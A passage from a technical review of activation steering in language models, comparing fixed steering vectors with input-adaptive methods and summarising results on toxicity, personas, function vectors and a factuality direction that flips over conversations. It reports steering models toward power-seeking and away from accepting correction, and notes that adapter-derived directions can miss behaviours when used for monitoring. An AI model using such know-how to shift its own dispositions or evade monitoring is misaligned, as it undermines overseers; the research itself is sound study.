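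*Similar axes do not guarantee similar results.* Gao and colleagues correlated the cosine between the axes of two inputs with the difference between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. Across pairs of inputs, the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the claim that sectors are unpredictable, but a noisy measure of these strengths would also give a correlation near zero. Measuring the same input several times would show how strong a correlation was possible.

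This last result does not contradict Braun and colleagues, who compared whole datasets. Knowing that one behaviour steers more reliably than another is not enough to predict which inputs steering will fail on.

### Answer basins

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, which makes individual reversals predictable. It defines an answer basin as all the texts with which a model could reach the same answer, and the basin's mass as the total probability of those texts. If 70% of a model's solutions to a sum end in 12 and 30% end in 15, the masses are 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of how the solutions are worded.

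They propose that the directions researchers find for correctness, safety or social bias mostly reflect how much probability the model already gives an answer. A correct-minus-wrong vector would then favour correct answers only because the model already gave them more probability in the examples used to build the vector. The direction would still be shared across questions, but it would represent the model's own preference rather than the concept in the label.

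To separate the two, Yu and colleagues built pairs of vectors, with each vector in a pair drawn from a different pool of questions. The model assigned more probability to the correct answer in one pool and to the wrong answer in the other. Each vector was the average correct-minus-wrong difference over 80 question pairs, so the labels meant the same thing in both. The team did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on three datasets covering school science, social bias and safety. When projected onto two dimensions, the vectors from the two pools pointed in nearly opposite directions.

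The projection may exaggerate the reversal. Yu and colleagues chose the two dimensions by running principal component analysis on both sets of differences together, which normally subtracts the overall average first. Suppose the differences in one pool cluster around (3, 1) and those in the other around (3, −1). These two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, but the analysis would pick out the second axis, where the pools differ, and along that axis the vectors are exactly opposite. Their cosine in the full activation space would show how similar the direction remains when the examples change.

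Their probes provide evidence independent of this projection. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, here to score correct answers above wrong ones. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first pool were more accurate than the baseline on new questions, and probes trained on the second pool were less accurate. Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank the one with more mass higher. With Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

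They then applied one fixed steering vector, built to favour correct answers, to Gemma-3-4B on the bias and safety questions. Steering raised the log-probability of the answer the model had initially favoured more than that of the other answer, even when the favoured answer was wrong. The vector seems to have amplified the model's existing preference.

If the same holds for personality questions, the ones that move the wrong way should be those on which the unsteered model prefers the other answer. Anyone with Braun and colleagues' data could check this from the original logits. Yu and colleagues also found that differences were longer and agreed more in direction when the gap in mass was larger, so high directional agreement may partly reflect the model's confidence in the source examples. However, they tested steering on only one model, and most of their measurements used fixed lists of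 possible answers.

### How specific a function vector is

A steering vector can work on many inputs even if its success doesn't depend on its exact direction. Function vectors provide a good test because each makes a model perform a specific task that it would otherwise learn from examples in the prompt. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) started from prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They made a second version of each prompt with the answers shuffled, so that dog might go with gato and cat with perro. They then found the attention heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer, averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts, and added the average to the activations on shuffled prompts.

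They tested English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and present-to-past tense conversion in a Qwen model, with 64 new prompts for each task. On the table's scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 means the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change to the activation at the last position of the prompt | Llama, translation | Qwen, past tense |
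|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Add structured comparison directions of the same length | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Add a random direction of the same length | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

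In Llama, only the function vector worked. The four comparison directions, including the random one, had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three comparison directions worked better than the function vector, so its success there is poor evidence that it is the one direction for the task.

Two of those three directions came from the task itself. One was the difference between the correct and shuffled activations for the same prompt, and the other was an average of such differences over other prompts. Their success shows that several directions can induce the task. Only the success of the third, the function vector of a different task, shows a lack of specificity. The two task-derived directions failed in Llama, although they describe how the model's activation changes when it sees correct examples.

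The vectors that worked were also 26 times as long as the natural difference between the prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. At natural length they had almost no effect. They may therefore work by a different mechanism from the one the model uses when it follows the examples. Shih and colleagues also kept the task but remapped its answer labels. The unedited models followed the new mapping, but the steering effect did not reverse with it, which suggests that the vectors partly pushed the models towards particular words. The main comparison used only one task and one layer for each model, so the difference between Llama and Qwen may come from the tasks.

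The same researchers did find a small subspace that kept its role across inputs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They estimated a 16-dimensional subspace for this bit from one set of sequences, then used it to flip the bit inside the model on new sequences without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after edits in random subspaces. One dimension was enough for this edit in one version, and two were enough in the other.

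In the first version, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new sequences. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, although that is well above the 0.4% expected by chance. A steering vector can therefore succeed even when it lies mostly outside a subspace that carries the relevant information.

### The case for better extraction

A defender of the fixed view can reply that these failures come from bad estimates of a direction that does exist. Averaging can miss such a direction. Suppose positive and negative activations differ on average by (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The two groups overlap almost completely along the line between their averages, where d′ is 0.2, but hardly at all along the second axis, where d′ is 10. A classifier that accounts for the noise would find the second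 axis, but a direction that separates examples well does not necessarily change behaviour.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, show how much extraction can matter. They tried to steer models towards 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of particular places, personas, academic experts and moods. Half of their source prompts began with an instruction to adopt the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's answer, and earlier work had used one of these throughout. The table gives the share of concepts they could steer in Llama-3.1-8B when they read the activations at each token:

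| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| New line | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

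Anyone who measured only at the closing marker, as the earlier work did, would have concluded that about nine in ten fears could not be steered. Moving the measurement by two tokens made three-quarters of them steerable. For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction.

Their second change accounts for differences in how strongly the instruction affects each example. An instruction to be afraid of snakes will affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky, but standard methods label both prompts as equally positive. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced these labels with the chosen token's amount of attention to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%.

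The choice of layers also mattered, as steering the layers with the most attention to the instruction worked better than steering those with the least. But this choice contributed little to the result for the 8-billion-parameter model, which did best with every layer steered. Each layer had its own vector, so the finding supports a set of fixed directions, one per layer.

These improvements cast doubt on claims that a type of concept cannot be steered. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B worked slightly better than prompting it for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 on the paper's scale), but much worse for imitating public figures (51.4 against 88.7). The paper suggests that steering struggles to supply knowledge or complex identities that are not already active in the context. Personas also had the lowest success rate with attention-based token choice,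 so they may be harder to steer. But the success rate for experts changed greatly with the extraction method, so the low rate for personas may also depend on how their vectors were extracted.

The reply doesn't yet account for the finding about individual inputs, because Davarmanesh and colleagues count the concepts they could steer, and a concept can count as steerable even if its vector fails on some prompts. Braun and colleagues also varied how they extracted the vectors, including whether they read the activation before the answer or at it, but the unreliable datasets remained unreliable.

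### Telling the two explanations apart

For a single vector v to work on every input, at least for small steps, it must satisfy s_iᵀv > 0 for every gradient s_i. Such a vector exists unless some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. For example, the gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3) differ greatly, but the vector (1, 0) works for both. No vector works for both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because they sum to zero.

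Training a vector directly for its effect on many inputs would search for such a direction without relying on averages. The vector would need testing on new inputs, because one that works on the training set is too easy to find. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a single vector will almost always work for 250 gradients, even if they are unrelated.

If the trained vector nearly eliminated reversals on new inputs, poor extraction had caused them. If reversals persisted at every layer as the training set grew, while a vector fitted to each input worked on that input, that would be good evidence that no common direction exists. Methods that choose a direction for each input would then be necessary.

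Meral and colleagues' results on image generators favour the first outcome, since fitted constant vectors did far better than averages. For language models, a direct comparison would use the 36 datasets of Braun and colleagues to test both vectors extracted by the method of Davarmanesh and colleagues and vectors trained for their effect. It should count the questions that move the wrong way, separating those where the model initially preferred the intended answer from those where it did not. If nearly all the remaining reversals fell in the second group, the vector would consistently strengthen the model's existing preference.

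## Local linearity of layers and steering that adapts to the input

Every later layer transforms a steering vector before it affects the output, and those layers can stretch or turn the same vector differently on different prompts. If v is a small change to a layer's input activation, the layer's output changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to that activation. (The pushforward used derivatives with respect to the weights instead.) If J were the same on every input, v would always change the layer's output in the same way, but the more J varies between inputs, the less reliably we can predict the effect on one prompt from the effect on another.

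### Comparing a layer's Jacobians

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, computed Jacobians of the same layer on many inputs, always at the last token. They decomposed each one into a sum of rank-1 terms, ordered by size:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the incoming change that lies along v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and sends it on along u_i. A few large terms dominated every Jacobian, so they kept only the m largest terms of each and compared two Jacobians, J and J′, with this score:

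similarity = ‖ΣUᵀU′Σ′‖_* / (‖Σ‖_F ‖Σ′‖_F)

The columns of U and U′ are the output directions u_i, and the diagonal matrices Σ and Σ′ hold the multipliers σ_i. The numerator is the sum of the product's singular values, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared multipliers. With m = 1, the score is the absolute cosine between the two leading output directions. With more terms, it resembles an average cosine in which larger terms count more.

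In Gemma-2-2B, they compared 50 Jacobians at each layer, taken from prompts about different concepts. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. When all the prompts were about clouds, the similarity varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle ones. If all the angles between two output subspaces were equal, and all the multipliers were too, a similarity of 0.8 would correspond to an angle of 37° and 0.5 to 60°. Two random m-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.85√(m/d), where d is the model's width (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). That gives 0.06 for m = 10 and 0.18 for m = 100.

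This case falls between the two views. The layer's linear map is local because it changes with the input, but the maps for different inputs are similar enough that one is a rough approximation of the others.

The score has two weaknesses as evidence about steering. The first is that a single large term can dominate it. Suppose two Jacobians each have multipliers 10, 1 and 1. They share their first output direction, and the other two output directions of one are perpendicular to those of the other. The score is then 100/102, or about 0.98, although the two subspaces share only one of their three directions.

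The more serious weakness is that the score leaves out the input directions v_i. If a layer's main term is σuaᵀ on one prompt and σubᵀ on another, with a and b perpendicular, the score is 1. But a steering vector along a has an effect through this term only on the first prompt. If b were −a, the effect would reverse on the second prompt and the score would still be 1. The high values therefore show that a layer tends to produce changes in the same directions on different inputs, but not that it responds to the same steering vectors.

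A direct test would multiply one steering vector by all 50 Jacobians, subtract the original vector from each product, and compare what remains. The subtraction is needed because each block adds its output to the residual stream, so every product includes the original vector, and this alone makes the products look alike.

Skifstad and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B and in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When they mixed prompts about code with prompts in Japanese, Jacobians were more alike within each group than between groups, but those from different groups were still similar.

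### How the error grows

As with weight changes, the Jacobian's prediction gets worse as the step grows. If a layer is smooth enough, the length of the error for a change δ to its input is at most ½L‖δ‖² for some constant L. Later layers then transform this error along with everything else. Skifstad and colleagues steer at every layer towards a reference path, made of the average activations on positive examples, and they bound the distance from that path at layer k:

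‖δ_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖‖δ₁‖ + Σ_i ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖(‖ε_i‖ + ½L_i‖δ_i‖²)

Here Φ_{k,i+1} is the product of the linear maps of the layers in between, including the correction that steering makes at each one. The term ε_i appears because no input would make the model follow a path of averages exactly. Whether errors matter depends mostly on Φ. If each of 20 layers multiplies an error by 1.1, the error grows to 6.7 times its original size, while at 0.9 per layer it shrinks to 12%.

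In Gemma-2-2B, the measured distances stayed below the bound at every layer. But the researchers had set each L_i to the largest value observed in sampled runs, so similar runs were almost certain to stay below the bound. The result doesn't show that the errors are small. In a harder test, they gave the model Japanese prompts and steered it towards activations from code. The linear prediction became less accurate and the bound looser, but the actual distance from the path remained stable.

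### An exact linear map for each input

Some claims that language models are locally linear mean something quite different. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrites a model's whole computation on one input as a multiplication by matrices. The method uses the fact that many non-linear steps in a transformer are products of the input and a factor that depends on the input. Normalisation divides an activation by its own typical size, gated activation functions multiply one quantity by a function of another, and attention multiplies value vectors by shares computed from queries and keys. Golden freezes these factors at the values they take on the given input. What remains is linear:

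y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + …

where the x_i are the vectors that represent the input tokens and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In several model families, with up to 70 billion parameters, the matrices reproduced y with a relative error of around one in a million at standard precision.

The function f(x) = x² shows how this differs from an ordinary Jacobian. Freezing one factor of x at 3 gives the linear map 3·x, which matches f exactly at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 3.1, the frozen map gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6. The frozen map thus reproduces the output at x = 3 but mispredicts how it changes, and steering depends on that change. Golden states that the match holds only at the chosen input and that the matrices are different for every input.

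An exact map for each input is no evidence of a direction that inputs share, because such a map exists for any function at all. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix

M = yxᵀ/‖x‖²

satisfies Mx = y. It has rank 1, so even an exact map of very low rank need not reflect anything about the network. Golden's matrices are more informative than M, since they come from the model's own computation. They also have very low rank, and their leading output directions correspond to words the model might plausibly say next. For the phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the", these included "most", which was the model's prediction. That helps to explain one prediction. A claim about shared directions would require comparing the matrices across inputs, as Skifstad and colleagues did with ordinary Jacobians.

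### Varying only the strength

If layers respond differently to different inputs, steering might work better when it adapts to each input. The smallest change to fixed-vector steering is to keep the direction and vary only how much of it to add.

One steering strength might not suit every input or layer, because activations differ in length. Normalisation removes an activation's length before the next computation, so the effect of adding a vector depends largely on how far it turns the activation. A perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 50 by 11°, but one of length 100 by only 6°.

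The steering method of Skifstad and colleagues uses a difference-in-means vector, scaled to length 1, at each layer. It sets a target for the activation's component along this vector v and adds

u = (β − v·z)Kv

where z is the current activation and β is the target. An activation that has already reached the target receives no push. The matrix K, which comes from the Jacobians, adjusts the direction to allow for what later layers will do. They compute K once, at the average activations on positive examples, and reuse it on every input. The direction Kv is therefore fixed for each layer.

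They compared this with two simpler methods on prompts that can lead to toxic text. One adds a fixed vector in the manner of Turner and colleagues. The other is a standard feedback controller that pursues the same targets without using Jacobians. The table gives the share of toxic continuations:

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback without Jacobians | Feedback with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
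| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 1.10% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% | 4.10% | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.16% | 0.60% | 0.12% |

The last two columns show the effect of reusing Jacobians, which varies by model. On Llama-3.2-1B, both controllers reached 0.04% toxicity, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192 without Jacobians and only to 11.9 with them. In a sweep over targets on highly toxic prompts, the controller without Jacobians did better on Gemma-2-9B, with 1.0% toxicity and 63% of word pairs distinct, compared with 1.5% and 56% for the Jacobian version. On Qwen-2.5-14B, both reached zero toxicity, but the Jacobian version produced more distinct word pairs, at 76% compared with 67%.

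Steering that improved truthfulness sometimes lowered performance on other tasks. On Qwen-2.5-32B, it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7 but lowered accuracy on MMLU from 82.8% to 75.4%.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength instead of setting a target. Their method, CLAS, changes an activation h to

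h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts, and the vector c and number c₀ are learned from ten prompts paired with the desired answers. The steered activation equals (I + dcᵀ)h + c₀d, so CLAS combines a rank-1 weight change with a constant steering vector along d. It is effectively a rank-1 LoRA update, except that the researcher chooses the output direction in advance.

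The fixed baseline used the same directions with one strength for all inputs and layers. Hsu and colleagues chose this strength by trying a range of values and scoring the resulting text. They also compared CLAS with LoRA and with ReFT, a method that trains a low-rank change to the activations. The table gives average scores on ten tasks, including translation, step-by-step mathematics and positive film reviews, none of which the prompts asked for explicitly:

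| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

The advantage over a fixed strength depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, it was 35 points for avoiding repetition, 34 for step-by-step mathematics and 22 for translation. For following instructions, positive sentiment, refusing toxic requests and pompous vocabulary, the two methods were within 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 50 test prompts per model. The steering needed seems to vary from word to word in translation and calculation but to stay about the same for changes of tone or style.

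Some of the large margins, though, seem to come from poor tuning of the fixed strength. On avoiding repetition, the fixed strength scored 94 on Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 96 of CLAS, but only 10 on Qwen2.5-7B, where CLAS again scored 96. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed strength scored 30, slightly below the 32 of the unsteered model, which made it an easy baseline to beat.

Adapting the strength was not enough by itself. Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS, an earlier method in which a probe at each layer sets how much of a common strength to apply. It did about as well as a fixed strength. They suggest it failed because it learns to detect when to steer rather than how much steering improves the answer, and because all layers share one overall scale.

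The clearest case for varying the strength is a task that a fixed strength cannot do. The model had to return a version of a text with negative sentiment, then one with positive sentiment, then an exact copy of the text. CLAS did this with one direction per layer by learning when to add it and when to subtract it, and it usually copied the text almost perfectly. Every fixed strength pushed both edited versions the same way. The results were similar for simple and complex vocabulary, and for wordy text and summaries. The strength, including its sign, can therefore depend on the context while the direction stays fixed.

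### What a learned strength hides

The success of CLAS would be better evidence for a fixed direction if other directions failed. Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe's directions with random ones and learned the strengths as before. Over all eleven of their tasks, the average scores were:

| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
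| Probe direction, learned strength | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random direction, learned strength | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Probe direction, fixed strength | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, steering along a random direction with a learned strength worked better than steering along a carefully chosen direction with a fixed strength. Adding to a single entry of the activation at each layer worked about as well as using a random direction.

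First-order theory helps explain this. Adding α times d changes the score on one input by α(s·d), where s is the gradient of the score. If α can take either sign, any direction that is not perpendicular to s can improve the score. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/60 with s, so it needs about 60 times the strength of a perfectly aligned one for the same effect. CLAS can't choose α freely for each input, because its strength must be a linear function of the activation, but it intervenes at every layer and every token.

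The direction still matters, since the probe's directions scored 12 to 22 points higher than random ones. That gap is better evidence that the chosen direction is special than the comparison between CLAS and a fixed strength. It also means that when a fixed vector backfires on an input, a negative strength along the same direction may be enough to fix it.

A direction that steers well can also be poor for monitoring. Hsu and colleagues tested how well each method's direction detected a concept, using only the activations' projection onto that direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over layers, the probe's directions were right 96% of the time. LoRA and ReFT both steered well, but their directions were right only 71% and 69% of the time, barely better than the 66% for random directions. A developer who uses a direction from a fine-tuned adapter to monitor for a behaviour could therefore miss most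 of what the probe would catch.

### Moving along a curve

Curved steering lets the steering direction vary across activation space. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that activations for some concepts lie on curved surfaces, so a long straight step would leave the region the model normally uses.

Their method uses polynomial kernel PCA, a form of principal component analysis that works on products of an activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. The method maps each activation to a short list of coordinates. The steering direction is the difference between the average coordinates of the positive and negative examples. To steer, they map the current activation to these coordinates, move it along the steering direction, and map the result approximately back to activation space. A straight line in the new coordinates is generally a curve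 in activation space. The part of the activation that the coordinates cannot represent stays unchanged.

They compared this with an ordinary difference-in-means vector on two small models. The first four rows give the largest rise in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points, and the others give the rise in a judge model's score out of 100:

| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
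|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Seeking wealth | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Seeking power | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Steering along the curve worked better than the straight vector in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Its largest advantage was on accepting correction, but the straight vector's effect there was close to zero, as it was for every multiple-choice behaviour in Phi-3.5-mini. The same kind of vector raised all four traits by at least 61 points in that model, so straight steering can affect the model. Scale may be part of the problem, because both methods give their direction a length of 1 but in different spaces, so the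 same nominal strength can move an activation by very different distances.

Raval and colleagues support their account with a measure of curvature. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into a few coordinates and reconstructs the activations from them. They divide the shortest distance between two points along the reconstructed surface by the straight-line distance between the points' coordinates. Many ratios were well above 1, which they interpret as evidence against linear geometry. But as they define it, the ratio also depends on scale. If the reconstruction multiplied every coordinate by 5, the surface would be flat and every ratio would be 5. Measuring both distances in activation space would remove this ambiguity.

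They also sorted the negative examples for one behaviour into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one, which suggests that different regions need different directions. But some of the difference would appear even if a single direction worked everywhere. Suppose the negative examples lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each is paired at random with a positive example at (2, 1) or (2, −1). The average differences for the two clusters are (2, −1) and (2, 1), which have a cosine of only 0.6, although moving along (1, 0) turns every negative example into a positive one. The effect is probably smaller in their data, because pairs that share a question match more closely than random pairs. Testing each cluster's vector on new prompts from its own cluster and from the others would show whether the differences matter for steering.

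Part of the curve's benefit may come from adapting the distance to the input, as CLAS does. A constant step in the new coordinates becomes a longer or shorter step in activation space, depending on the starting point. In Llama-3.2-1B, for the three behaviours on which the curve outperformed the straight vector, the length of this step had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.54 with the distance to the matching positive example. For the four traits, the correlation was between −0.002 and 0.14, and the curve did worse on three of them. It also did worse on accepting correction, where the correlation was −0.42. With only eight concepts this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the curve helps when it happens to set a suitable strength. Giving the straight vector the same step length on each input would separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

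### Computing the shift from the context

At the very end of a language model, a fixed direction exists by construction. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out, the log-probability of one possible next token minus that of another is

log p(y₊|x) − log p(y₋|x) = h(x)·(e₊ − e₋)

where h(x) is the model's final vector for the prompt x, and e₊ and e₋ are the fixed output vectors of the two tokens. The direction that favours "yes" over "no" is therefore the same on every prompt. A behaviour like politeness, though, involves different words in different places, so each pair of words brings its own direction.

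MetaSteer replaces the fixed vector with low-rank adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of attention at every layer. It trains them on pairs of answers, one that shows a given concept and one that does not, to make the first more likely relative to the second. The same adapters serve all concepts, including ones absent from training, so the model has to infer from its input which concept to show.

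The shift in activations then varies with the context, as it generally does after changes to queries and keys. The immediate change at each adapted matrix still lies in a fixed, low-dimensional subspace, and the context determines only its coordinates there. Attention and later layers can spread this change over more dimensions.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with the strongest method reported for each of three benchmarks. AxBench tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2, and CLaS-Bench tests whether it can answer in a given language, on a scale from 0 to 100:

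| Model | AxBench, reference | AxBench, MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench, reference | CLaS-Bench, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

On the third benchmark, which tests personality traits, each side scored higher on three models, and every score was within 0.1 of the maximum of 5. In each model family, the advantage on the first two benchmarks was smaller for the larger model.

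The AxBench evaluation compared MetaSteer with prompting, so the margin there doesn't show how MetaSteer compares with a fixed vector. Training on thousands of concepts could simply teach a small model to more reliably follow requests to express a concept, which larger models already do fairly well.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average shift for each concept with that concept's difference-in-means vector, which is more relevant to the question of fixed directions. The cosine varied between concepts, and they point out that a low value does not rule out some other fixed direction. A high value would not establish one either, since individual shifts can differ from their average. It would be more useful to know how much of each individual shift the average accounts for.

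### What a win over a fixed vector proves

Most adaptive methods include fixed steering as a special case. CLAS becomes a constant vector at each layer when c is zero, and Curveball becomes ordinary linear steering when the polynomial has degree 1. The more flexible version can therefore fit its training examples at least as well, so only results on new prompts are evidence that adapting helps. The comparisons above use new prompts, but they usually change several things besides whether the steering adapts.

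In the main comparison between CLAS and fixed steering on Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline has one adjustable number, chosen from a few candidates. CLAS has 4,097 at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total, and learns them from the wording of the desired answers. A fairer baseline would learn one constant per layer from the same answers, or even a whole constant vector. Fitted constant vectors far outperformed averaged ones in the image generators of Meral and colleagues, so an adaptive method may beat a difference-in-means vector because it is fitted rather than because it adapts to the input.

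More trainable parameters do not guarantee a better result. With ten example answers, Hsu and colleagues found no consistent gain from giving LoRA and ReFT a higher rank. CLAS beat both on three of the four models by using one sensible direction per layer and learning its strength, without training the output direction itself. However, CLAS had extra information from its labelled prompts, and a higher rank might help with more example answers.

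If an adaptive method beats fixed steering in a fair comparison, which part of the fixed view this counts against depends on what the method varies. When only the strength varies, the result refutes the claim that one push has the same effect everywhere, but the direction can still be fixed. Evidence against a fixed direction would have to come from methods like Curveball and MetaSteer, but their baselines are weaker or of a different kind, and their changes in strength and direction are hard to separate.

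A simple control for CLAS would keep the trained method but give each prompt the strengths computed for another prompt. If the scores hardly fell, the gain would come from better tuning, and a constant strength at each layer would be enough. If they fell to the level of the fixed baseline, the gain would depend on matching the strength to the input. For a curved or context-dependent method, the control could swap only the directions between prompts and keep each prompt's own lengths, which would directly test whether different inputs need different directions.

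## Directions followed through a conversation

A conversation is a good test of whether a direction still works when the context changes, because a researcher can ask the same question at every turn while the text before it grows. Unrelated prompts also differ in subject and wording. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on a direction for factual accuracy, mainly in the language model Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

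### Fitting a factuality direction

They began with generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the true answer to half of them, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the word "yes". They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation h as the model processed the answer. A logistic regression fitted to 90% of the questions then gave each answer a score:

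φ = w·h + b

The vector w is the factuality direction, b is a constant, and a positive score classes the answer as factual. The margin adds up the gaps between true and false answers:

margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

Suppose the true and false answers score 3 and −2 on the vacuum question, and 1 and −1 on whether the model has conscious experiences. The gaps are 5 and 2, so the margin, their sum, is 7. If a conversation changes the second pair of scores to −2 and 1, the second gap becomes −3 and the margin falls to 2. The margin is still positive even though the false answer now scores higher on the second question, so Lampinen and colleagues computed separate margins for generic questions and for questions on the conversation's topic.

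They fitted their first direction on questions with no conversation before them. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples of wrong answers. By the third turn, false answers to new questions scored higher than true ones along this direction. A direction for ethics also flipped. The first direction may therefore have tracked the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate truth from the expected answer, they refitted the direction on questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by actual truth, and used the refitted direction in the main experiments.

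### What changed during the conversations

They then replayed two scripts that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions turned negative in both conversations. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

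| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness figures are consistent with 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so the question sets may be small, but the drop is large. It is debatable whether "no" is the factual answer to every question about a model's consciousness, but the chakras result does not have that problem.

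The consciousness questions also flipped when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn where the model criticised its earlier answers moved the topic questions part of the way back. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the scores very little, and one about a language model gaining consciousness changed them somewhat more.

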